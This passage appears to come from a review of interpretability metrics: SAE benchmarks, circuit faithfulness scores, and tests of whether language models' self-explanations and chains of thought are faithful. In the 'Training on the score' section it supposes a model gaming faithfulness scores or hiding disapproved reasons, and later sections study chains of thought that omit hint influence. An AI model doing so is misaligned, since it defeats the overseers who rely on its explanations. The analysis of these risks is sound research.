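Chanin next tested whether the scores could tell different SAEs apart. He trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Two used the Matryoshka design, which trains nested groups of latents so that each group can reconstruct the activity by itself.

Most scores rose as training went on, but SCR and TPP fell with 500 latents set to zero. TPP rose for all four SAEs when only 10 were set to zero, but fell for all four at 50 or more. SCR fell for two of the four even at 10, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens.

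Chanin's analysis shows that the scores fell later in training, but it leaves out the untrained starting point. It therefore doesn't support his claim that the scores imply an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, which would be absurd. In a separate check with 10 latents, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both metrics, while the trained one scored 0.21 on SCR and 0.05 on TPP.

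A fall in the score could also reflect a real decline, since SAEs are trained for reconstruction and sparsity, not for separating concepts. *SAEBench* describes how sparsity can stop a latent for words starting with S from activating on an arbitrary 5% of those words, because other latents already cover them. The case for a real decline is weaker for TPP, where the same SAEs can seem to improve or get worse depending on how many latents the researcher removes.

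Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ much less than these four. For a harder test, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants from three random starts each. The variants differ only in how many nested groups each training step uses. Nine snapshots of each run gave 108 scores per metric. He then split the variance in each metric into differences between variants, between random starts and between snapshots.

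In simulations of pure noise, differences between variants made up more than 20% of the total variation less than once in 1,000 trials. Only seven of 34 metrics exceeded 20%, counting each setting of a score separately. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the others were sae-probes with one and with five latents and the main RAVEL score. The explanation score reached 16%, which Chanin counts as weak evidence of a real difference. SCR and TPP with 10 latents reached 9% and 10%, and on each of these scores, a different variant ranked best for each of the three random starts.

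RAVEL's pass is less convincing than the other six. The simulation treated all 108 scores as independent, but snapshots from one run resemble each other. Random starts accounted for 26% of the variance in RAVEL scores, slightly more than the 25% from the variants, and the rankings from different starts correlated at only 0.20 on average.

A metric can also fail this test because the variants don't differ in the property it measures. If all four separate concepts equally well, a valid score for concept separation shouldn't distinguish them. Reconstruction error distinguished them easily, but it measures a different property.

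### Why agreement falls when autoencoders are similar

Chanin also checked whether different metrics rank SAEs in the same order. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 across the four very different SAEs and 0.08 across the four similar ones.

Noise alone could explain the drop. Suppose two metrics measure the same quality, each with an independent error of variance 1. If the true quality of the SAEs has variance 0.8, the expected correlation is 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. If the true differences between the SAEs are a third as large, their variance is about 0.09 and the correlation falls to 0.09/1.09, or 0.08. The correlation falls because the true differences are now small compared with the error, even though the metrics are as accurate as before.

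The other possibility is that the metrics measure different things. A big change in design may improve several properties at once, while a small one may improve some at the expense of others. Averaging more runs would help to decide between the two explanations, since it would restore agreement under the first but not under this one. The averages are imprecise, because each correlation compares rankings of only four SAEs and the result for similar SAEs uses one random start. Under either explanation, a researcher choosing between close variants can't assume that the one that scores better on one metric would also score better on another.

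### Testing the scores against a known truth

The easiest way to validate a new score is to compare it with an established one. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores an SAE by how its latents respond to pairs of contrasting stories. It treats SAEBench's explanation scores as "ground truth" and reports a rank correlation of 0.71 with them. But Gulko, Peng and Kumar had adjusted a penalty for less sparse SAEs to maximise this agreement, and without the penalty the correlation was 0.55. Both scores may partly track sparsity, and any fault in the explanation score would carry over to a score tuned to match it.

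Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a real language model, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial data built from 16,384 known features, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. Each sample is the sum of the directions of about 34 active features. Some features are far more common than others, and many form hierarchies. For example, a feature for a dog breed could be active only when the feature for dogs is.

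Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, and he assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. He measured the SAEs' true quality in two ways. The first pairs latents with features and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. The second is an F1 score for whether each latent is active at the same times as its feature.

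He then built artificial versions of the tests. A probing task might be to predict whether feature 1,347 is active. As a control, he included tasks about rarer features that the SAEs should not have learned, so scores on those tasks should be unrelated to quality. This table gives rank correlations with the first measure of quality. The three columns are for 1, 4 and 16 latents in sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 in TPP and SCR.

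| Test | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, control (single features) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, control | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best, but with 16 latents its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, so it could do little to distinguish good SAEs from better ones. TPP did not correlate with quality at its standard setting, and at every setting it tracked quality better on the control features than on the features it was supposed to test. *SAEBench* also warns that SAEs trained on a random language model scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on a real one, though it notes that the classifiers start from different accuracies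 in the two models, so the scores may not be comparable.

SCR correlated well with SAE quality when it used 10 latents, but with 500 the better SAEs scored lower. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it on SCR with 10 latents, possibly because a perfect SAE needs only one latent for each feature, so removing ten also removes information the classifier could use.

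Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP. The case against TPP is strong at the standard setting. For SCR, he also cites three altered versions of the synthetic data, on which SCR's correlation with quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, so chance could account for much of the range.

Even with the truth available, the two measures of quality captured different properties. Only the F1 measure penalises latents that are active too often. Sparse probing of single features with 16 latents had a correlation of 0.49 with the direction measure and −0.22 with F1. Chanin counts a score as successful if it tracks either measure, which is a lenient standard.

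### From synthetic data to language models

The synthetic data reproduce several patterns that researchers have seen in language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite poor reconstruction, as they seemed to in the original benchmark. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. Reconstruction error can therefore distinguish SAEs very reliably without identifying the one that recovers features best.

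This evidence is partly circular, because some of the patterns in language models come from the same benchmark that Chanin used the synthetic data to audit. This matters less for large differences between designs, where the metrics broadly agree. Other evidence doesn't depend on the suite, such as the finding that ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activity beat SAEs at detecting concepts in both settings.

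The data also represent every feature as a single direction, which may be wrong for some concepts in real models. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are related, so the researchers had to guess these settings. A score that fails under these favourable conditions is suspect, but passing does not guarantee that it works on a real model.

Chanin couldn't test the explanation score or RAVEL against a known truth in this audit. The explanation score, which researchers most often read as a measure of interpretability, needs text to describe, and the artificial features have none. RAVEL needs a language model whose answers it can change.

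The explanation score and RAVEL were both tested on damaged versions of a real SAE. Shuffling the decoder, so that each latent writes the wrong direction back into the model, left the explanation score at 0.79 but lowered the RAVEL score from 0.70 to 0.29. The explanation score doesn't depend on the decoder, so it can't detect this kind of damage. An SAE with random weights and the same number of active latents had an explanation score of 0.69, close to what a judge could get by always predicting no activity.

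### Do interpretable autoencoders steer better?

A score can also be trusted more if it predicts something useful. SAEs can be used for *steering*, which means changing a model's text by increasing a latent's activity as the model writes. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's explanation score with how well it steered. A language model gave the steered text three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and one very low grade lowers the score sharply.

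The two scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the SAE with the better explanation score also steered better in about 65% of the 4,005 pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Sparsity may explain part of this link, much as class size explained part of the link between code metrics and faults. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs of similar sparsity, the average correlation fell to 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and −0.22 in one of the densest groups, though the negative correlation could easily be due to chance. Sparsity might also make some SAEs both easier to describe and better at steering, in which case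 controlling for it would remove a real effect.

Noise probably weakened the correlation too. Each SAE's steering score came from 100 latents and five test instructions per latent, and the averages were below 0.2 on a scale that goes up to 2.

A weak correlation with steering gives researchers little reason to choose an SAE for steering by its explanation score. It doesn't show that the score is a bad measure of how easily people can describe latents, because the score tests when a latent is active, while steering depends on what the latent does to the output. To test the score as a measure of understanding, researchers would need an outcome closer to understanding, such as whether people find a planted fault sooner with the higher-scoring SAE.

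Wang and colleagues also tried steering only with the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This raised the average steering score on the smaller Gemma model from 0.13 to 0.33. The percentage gain barely correlated with the explanation score (−0.07), and they conclude that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens for the most effective latents. But the comparison doesn't show whether the latents that steer best are harder to interpret, because the explanation scores were for whole SAEs, not the selected latents, and an SAE that steers badly at first has more room for a large percentage gain.

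## Faithfulness scores for circuits

Steering tests what a single latent does to a model's output, but most tasks need many parts of the model working together. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers believe performs a particular task. In language models, the components are usually attention heads, which move information from one word to another, and the small networks between them, which process each word separately.

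The best-known circuit comes from GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained this behavior with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they grouped into seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by its faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The results supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it.

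### How to score a circuit

To score a circuit, researchers *ablate* everything outside it, meaning they replace the activity of those parts with uninformative values. They then measure how well the model still does the task. For the indirect-object task, they usually measure the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next word, so the logit difference here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

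Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use the formula

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m(G) is the full model's performance, m(C) is the circuit's, and m(∅) is the performance with every component ablated. If the logit differences are 3 for the full model, 2.4 for the circuit and −1 for the empty circuit, the score is 3.4/4, or 0.85. Wang and colleagues left out the empty circuit and divided m(C) by m(G), which would give 0.80 in this example. By that formula, their own circuit scored 87%.

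The score can be negative or exceed 100%, even though it looks like a share of the model's performance. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, give three examples from multiple-choice questions about marketing. They measured performance as the probability of the correct answer minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. Their baseline was the model's performance on an altered question without the key information.

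| Question | Full model | Baseline | Circuit | Usual score | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On the first question, the full model beats the baseline by only 0.12, so a change of 0.03 in the circuit's performance would move its score by 0.25. On the second, the model does better without the key information. This makes the denominator negative, so a circuit that does worse than the full model scores above 1.

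Wu and Barez propose a bounded score:

1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|, 1).

This score penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse, which makes sense because the circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's behaviour. But a small denominator can still distort the result. The circuits for the first and third questions both score 0, although one differs from the model's performance by 0.14 and the other by 1.09.

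### Sensitivity to the method of ablation

In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that the indirect object circuit's score depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Zero ablation* replaces activity with zeros, *mean ablation* with an average over many prompts, and *resample ablation* with the activity from another prompt. Wang and colleagues had used averages over prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Miller and colleagues found that several other choices also mattered:

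- **Nodes or edges.** Ablating individual connections (edges) gave much higher scores than ablating whole components (nodes).
- **Replacement values.** Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- **Word positions.** The original circuit specifies where in the sentence each head matters. Ignoring this and treating all positions alike lowered the score.
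- **Prompts.** The circuit scored higher when the sentence began "When John and Mary" than when it began "When Mary and John", with John as the giver in both.

The test that best matched the circuit's description used edges and specific word positions. Its median score was well over 100%.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found scores in the tens of thousands of percent on some individual prompts. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even if it behaves nothing like the model on some prompts.

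Some of these choices change what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny, hand-built model that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation leaves this information intact and the circuit doesn't need the connection. Zero ablation removes the information, so the circuit does need it. Both results are valid, because zero ablation treats working out the position as part of the task, while resample ablation takes the position as given. A faithfulness score therefore has no definite meaning until researchers specify the ablation.

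Ablation choices can also change which of two circuits scores higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made circuits of equal size by swapping components in and out of published ones. They scored each circuit by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked whether the higher-scoring circuit in each pair also gave better answers on new prompts. In the indirect-object task, the better circuit was the one that agreed with the full model more often. In the year-range task, the circuit had to complete a range of years with an end date later than the start.

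| Ablation used for the score | Indirect object: pairs misranked | Average loss | Year comparison: pairs misranked | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 6.1% | 2.8 points | 4.4% | 1.2 points |
| Mean | 24.7% | 6.3 points | 6.2% | 1.1 points |
| Zero | 19.5% | 15.0 points | 53.4% | 25.5 points |

The loss is how much worse the higher-scoring circuit's answers were, in percentage points, when the score misranked a pair. With zero ablation on the year task, the score misranked more than half the pairs. Among circuits found by four automatic search methods, it misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs even with resample ablation.

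The test on new prompts also used resample ablation, so it favors the first row of the table and isn't an independent check on which circuit is better. Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to ablation, which gives the circuit inputs it would not receive when the model runs normally. Restoring some of the original activity corrected the wrong choice in 96 of 100 selected cases. This supports their explanation for those cases but doesn't show how often it applies to others.

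### Circuits that fail on variants of a task

A circuit can also score well on one set of prompts and badly on another version of the same task. Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks, including seven for indirect objects, by changing details such as the number of people or whether a sentence was active or passive. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants.

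Some drop in score could come from the choice of test prompts, so Rai and colleagues estimated a *noise floor* for each variant by randomly redrawing its test prompts many times and measuring how much the score varied. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer only if its score fell below that of the other variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two noise floors.

Of 136 pairs of circuits, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. For indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, six of the seven pairs transferred in one direction and one in neither. A one-way failure may mean only that one circuit contains the other's mechanism plus something extra, so the pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. The noise floor accounts only for the choice of test prompts, so some failures might disappear if researchers searched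 for the circuits again with new prompts.

High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% were shared with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both. The search had apparently combined two mechanisms, which couldn't be seen from the mixed circuit's faithfulness scores.

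### Necessity and sufficiency

Faithfulness scores test whether a circuit is *sufficient*, meaning that it can do the task with everything else ablated. A circuit is *necessary* if the model can't do the task without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a score for each, where M is average performance:

sufficiency = M(everything except the circuit ablated) / M(full model)

necessity = 1 − M(circuit ablated) / M(full model)

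Sufficiency and necessity can differ sharply. Suppose a model has two heads that can each copy the right name, and its logit difference is 4. With only the first head working, the difference is 3.8, so that head's sufficiency is 0.95. If researchers ablate the first head instead, the second takes over and the difference is again 3.8, so the first head's necessity is only 0.05. A head that carries word order might have high necessity but low sufficiency, since the model needs it for the task but other heads must work with it.

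These formulas don't account for the empty circuit's score, which matters when answers can be right by chance. If a model answers 80% of four-choice questions correctly and an empty circuit gets 25% right by chance, the empty circuit has a sufficiency of 0.31. The review recommends comparing both scores with those of random sets of components the same size as the circuit, which would reveal this problem.

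*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections, and every circuit outperformed all 100. But when Wu and Barez looked for circuits behind single astronomy questions, a standard search method needed about 100,000 connections, a quarter of the model's total, to do better than random selection.

A component can be necessary for a task because the model needs it for every task. The review therefore adds a *specificity* score, which divides the effect of ablating the circuit on the target task by the sum of its effects on that task and a set of control tasks. If the ablation lowers performance by 3 points on indirect objects and by 1 point on each of three controls, specificity is 3/6, or 0.5. Adding three controls that the ablation doesn't affect would leave the score unchanged, but adding three that each drop by 1 point would lower it to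 0.33, so the score depends on the choice of controls.

### Different explanations with the same score

More than one explanation may fit even a perfect faithfulness score. An explanation is *identifiable* if the evidence rules out all the alternatives. The XOR function, for instance, outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the right output for all four input combinations, so the outputs alone can't show which one the network uses.

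In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They also found an average of 535.8 consistent ways per circuit to read its neurons as logic gates.

They then tried a stricter test. They changed an intermediate value in a proposed algorithm, made the corresponding change inside the network, and checked whether the outputs still agreed. For just two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to map them onto the network that passed perfectly.

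As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Keeping only the simplest circuits still left more than one. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates.

XOR has only four basic inputs, so a circuit needs to get very little right to count as perfect. Language tasks should rule out more competing circuits. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were also tiny. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

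An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour can use any circuit that works reliably. But someone who wants to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs needs to choose between explanations that match on the tested inputs but might differ on others.

### Testing each step of an explanation

One way to rule out more explanations is to test their intermediate steps as well as their final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat an explanation as a readable program whose steps should correspond to stages of the network. They propose four axioms:

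| | One step at a time | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| The program predicts the network's internal state | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Putting the program's result into the network leaves its output unchanged | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Each axiom allows an error rate ε. Write xᵢ for the network's activity after stage i, hᵢ for the program's step i, and α for a rule that translates activity into the program's symbols. Component equivalence then requires

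P(α(xᵢ) = hᵢ(α(xᵢ₋₁))) ≥ 1 − ε.

The second column of the table is needed because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong 5% of the time, the whole program could be wrong on as many as half of all inputs.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small model that decides whether a logical formula can be true. They compared two descriptions of 34 neurons that evaluate the formula. The more detailed one mispredicted the neurons' state on up to 18.2% of formulas, and the simpler one on up to 30.9%. But when they put each description's predictions into the network, the detailed one changed the final answer on up to 1.3% of formulas and the simpler one on only up to 0.3%. A score based only on outputs would have ranked the simpler description higher, even though it was worse at predicting the neurons.

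Whether an explanation satisfies the axioms depends on what counts as the same internal state. In a second model, which does modular addition, Palumbo and colleagues treated two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream, and the explanation matched perfectly on the test data. When they instead rounded the values at one step of the computation to one decimal place, the error rate was 100%. The first rule ignores differences that don't affect the answer, but it makes the test of internal states much closer to a test of outputs.

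Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but possibly not sufficient, a limitation they share with Weyuker's properties for code metrics. The axioms also don't test whether people can understand the program.

### Comparing models without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an explanation, without choosing what that explanation is. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task, and then compare the models' internal activity. If a model is usually closer to its own variant than to the other model, the two probably work differently. If it is closer to its own variant only about half the time, the test can't tell them apart. The resulting score, *congruity*, runs from 0 for models the test always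 separates to 1 for models it can't separate.

Sun and Toneva tested congruity on six hand-written algorithms that detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its elements. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but 0.01 between the two groups. On the indirect object task, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia model family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models.

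The agreement is not fully independent evidence, because the test uses the circuits from those studies to decide which components to alter. If a circuit leaves out something important, the variants may work differently from the original. A high score also doesn't reveal the algorithm, though it could let researchers study a small model in place of a large one.

### Matching claims to the evidence

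Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think researchers should state what quantity they are estimating, which interventions they used, and which rival explanations the evidence can't rule out. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) calls for similar disclosure. For the indirect object circuit, it would be much stronger to claim "this is how GPT-2 Small identifies indirect objects" than to make the careful claim that 87% of the average logit difference remains on these sentence templates after mean-ablating everything outside the circuit, and that other circuits might preserve as much.

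In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so some of these claims may be loosely worded in ways that specialists would not misread.

Ablation results averaged over prompts can't show that a component was necessary for a particular answer, as Joshi and colleagues also argue. But researchers can run the same network on the same prompt with and without the component, which doctors can't do with a patient and a drug. The harder problem is deciding which replacement values count as the component's absence, and Miller and colleagues showed how much faithfulness scores depend on this choice.

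*Understanding AI from the Inside* turns many of these concerns into a reporting protocol. Researchers define the behaviour and what would count as success, choose baselines, and repeat the analysis with different settings. They then measure how accurately the method assigns causal effects, how much of the behaviour it explains, how stable the findings are, whether the circuit passes the causal tests, and whether people can use the explanation. Finally, they report all results, including unfavourable ones.

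One of the protocol's stability measures would show how sensitive a circuit's score is to the ablation method. It is the highest score across reasonable settings minus the lowest, divided by the average. A circuit that scores 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 under three ablation methods has a sensitivity of 0.67, which readers couldn't see if a paper reported only the 0.9. But stability is not enough by itself. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a search method could get a perfect score for overlap between its circuits by returning the same circuit for every task.

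The protocol doesn't settle which ablation to use or how high a score should be, and its creators accept that such thresholds may have little theoretical basis. It does include a direct test of understanding, which compares how well people predict the model's behaviour with and without the explanation. The indirect object circuit has 963 connections in Geng and colleagues' version, so people may not be able to use it to make such predictions even if its faithfulness score is high. The review also warns that an explanation that makes sense to interpretability researchers may not make sense to other experts.

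## Faithfulness scores for a language model's own explanations

A language model's own explanation of its answer is much easier to follow than a circuit with hundreds of connections. The model can give its reasons after answering, in a *post-hoc explanation*, or write out its reasoning first, in a *chain of thought*. Both are usually plausible. To score their faithfulness, researchers have to find out whether the stated reasons produced the answer.

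### The counterfactual test

In the *counterfactual test*, researchers insert a word into a question and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, they check whether the new explanation mentions the word. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from a task of judging whether a text supports a statement.

In the first example, a teacher warns her students about their behaviour in a museum, and the model must judge the statement that she wants them to enjoy the trip. The model answered that the text neither supports nor contradicts the statement. When the researchers inserted "exultantly" before "enjoy", the model changed its answer to "contradicts". Its explanation mentioned the new word, so the explanation passed. In the second example, the model was 99.8% confident that the text left open whether a man was outdoors.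 When the researchers added the word "greyish" to describe a building, the model became 93.8% confident that he was outdoors. Its explanation cited only the fact that he was sweeping the ground, so the explanation failed.

The plain score is the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations mention. A correlational version, the phi-CCT, also uses the insertions that made no difference. Let a and b be the numbers of answer-changing insertions that the explanations do and don't mention, and c and d the same for the other insertions. Then

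plain score = a / (a + b)

phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

Suppose 4 of 10 insertions change the answer:

| Explanations | a | b | c | d | Plain score | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Repeat the whole question | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that repeats the question gets a perfect plain score while revealing nothing about its reasons. (Strictly, the phi-CCT in the last row is 0/0, which researchers count as no correlation.)

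### Longer explanations

Siegel and colleagues ran these tests on 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each of three tasks. The tasks were judging statements, as above, answering common-sense questions, and spotting which of two sentences makes no sense. They also asked many of the models for shorter or longer explanations.

Longer explanations raise the plain score because they mention more of everything. But a large Qwen model had higher correlational scores when its explanations were short, because random insertions rarely change an answer. On the third task, only 1.4% of insertions changed this model's choice, so nearly all the extra mentions in a long explanation were of words that hadn't affected its choice.

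A hypothetical model shows how much this matters:

| Explanations | Answer-changing words mentioned | Other words mentioned | phi-CCT if 50% of insertions change the answer | phi-CCT if 1.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 50% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Comprehensive | 90% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ranking reverses even though the explanations are equally informative in both columns. Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a third score, F-AUROC, which is the area under the curve of the two mention rates plotted against each other for every length of explanation. The score runs from 0.5 for no information to 1. The hypothetical model would score 0.89 no matter how often the insertions changed its answer.

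All the scores rose with task accuracy, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family. This may mean that capable models explain themselves more faithfully. But Siegel and colleagues point out that on common-sense tasks, a capable model's real reasons are probably also the ones people find plausible. A model that had only learned to give plausible reasons would therefore score well too.

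The test also relies on matching words. It misses synonyms, and it would count "the colour greyish is irrelevant" as a mention.

### Training on the score

Siegel and colleagues warn against trusting these scores once developers train models on them, another case of Goodhart's law. A model rewarded for its plain score could learn to repeat its input. The correlational scores are harder to game, but a model could still learn to list only adjectives and adverbs, since the test inserts no other kinds of words. Worse, it could learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would disapprove of its real reasons.

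Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tried to train two small models to explain their own answers more faithfully. They rewarded an explanation if it mentioned an insertion that changed the answer or left out one that didn't. Half the insertions in the training data changed the answer, so a model gained nothing by mentioning all of them or none.

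With inserted words, the phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.54 for one model and 0.40 for the other. The explanations didn't copy more of the question, but they got shorter, which may leave readers with less context. After training on random words, the better model scored only 0.18 on hints about someone's opinion, and training on hints didn't carry over to random words. This suggests the models didn't learn a general habit of disclosing influences.

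Before training, Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions changed the answer, and they didn't update these results as the models changed. Some of the improvement may therefore come from shifts in the models' decisions rather than from better explanations.

### Deciding what counts as a mention

Many researchers insert a hint instead of a word, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and then judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three ways of judging this, using 10,276 chains of thought from cases where one of 12 models had switched to the hinted answer.

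Matching against a list of 38 text patterns classed 74.4% of the chains of thought as faithful. Sending the chains without a match to a panel of three language models raised the figure to 82.6%. With Claude Sonnet 4, a stricter language-model judge, it was 69.7%. The choice of method also affected rankings, with one Qwen model placing first of 12 under the panel and seventh under Sonnet.

The panel and Sonnet disagreed most on chains with hints about someone's opinion, of which the panel accepted 97.3% and Sonnet 53.9%. They agreed on 56.5% of these chains, but at those acceptance rates they would have agreed on about 54% by chance.

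In a typical disputed case, the model's explanation mentions that the professor suggested B, then says that the model's own careful analysis also leads to B. The text patterns classify this as faithful because it mentions the hint, while Sonnet classifies it as unfaithful because it doesn't give the hint as a reason. Young finds both readings defensible, but Sonnet's seems better for a faithfulness score because the model switched to B after seeing the hint, which makes its claim to have reached B independently doubtful. But Sonnet could also be lenient, and Young had no human judgements to check any of the methods against.

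Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain can omit a hint without being unfaithful, because a short text has to leave out most of the computation. They asked models for many chains per question and checked whether any chain mentioned the hint. With a professor's hint, the rate at which at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was almost 0.9 for one model and under 0.5 for two others. For two other kinds of hint, extra chains made little difference.

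Even with the rate of 0.9, the explanations could be poor. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 independent chains would mention it 89% of the time, but a user normally sees only one chain.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these measure *self-consistency*, which is whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. A model could produce answers by one internal process and matching explanations by another, and still pass. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, and the results differed widely between tests.

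Parcalabescu and Frank's score, CC-SHAP, uses SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. Suppose three words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer but 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to the explanation. The cosine similarity is 0.46, compared with 1 for identical contributions. Parcalabescu and Frank see CC-SHAP as a small step towards the model's internals and don't claim that it measures faithfulness.

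A failure is more informative than the word "self-consistency" suggests, although the objection is right about what a pass shows. Researchers test whether an insertion changed the model's answer by experiment, rather than relying on the model's own report. With randomness turned off, the insertion is the only difference between the two runs. For this reason, Cheah and colleagues treat observable influence as a proxy for internal computation. If "greyish" changed the answer, it affected the computation, and an explanation that leaves it out has missed a cause. The experiment can't show how the word had its effect. The word may have shifted the model's focus to another part of the text, which then decided the answer.

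Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps people or programs predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores explanations by how much they improve a predictor's accuracy in anticipating the model's answers to related questions. Explanations often helped across 18 leading models. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had behaved the same way, even when the other models were stronger.

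That comparison is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the particular model, since plausibility alone wouldn't give a model's own explanations an advantage. It doesn't prove that the model introspects. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers introspection unlikely, because a model generates explanations the same way it generates answers and has no information about how it reached those answers. The advantage may instead arise because the same reasons influence both a model's answers and its explanations.

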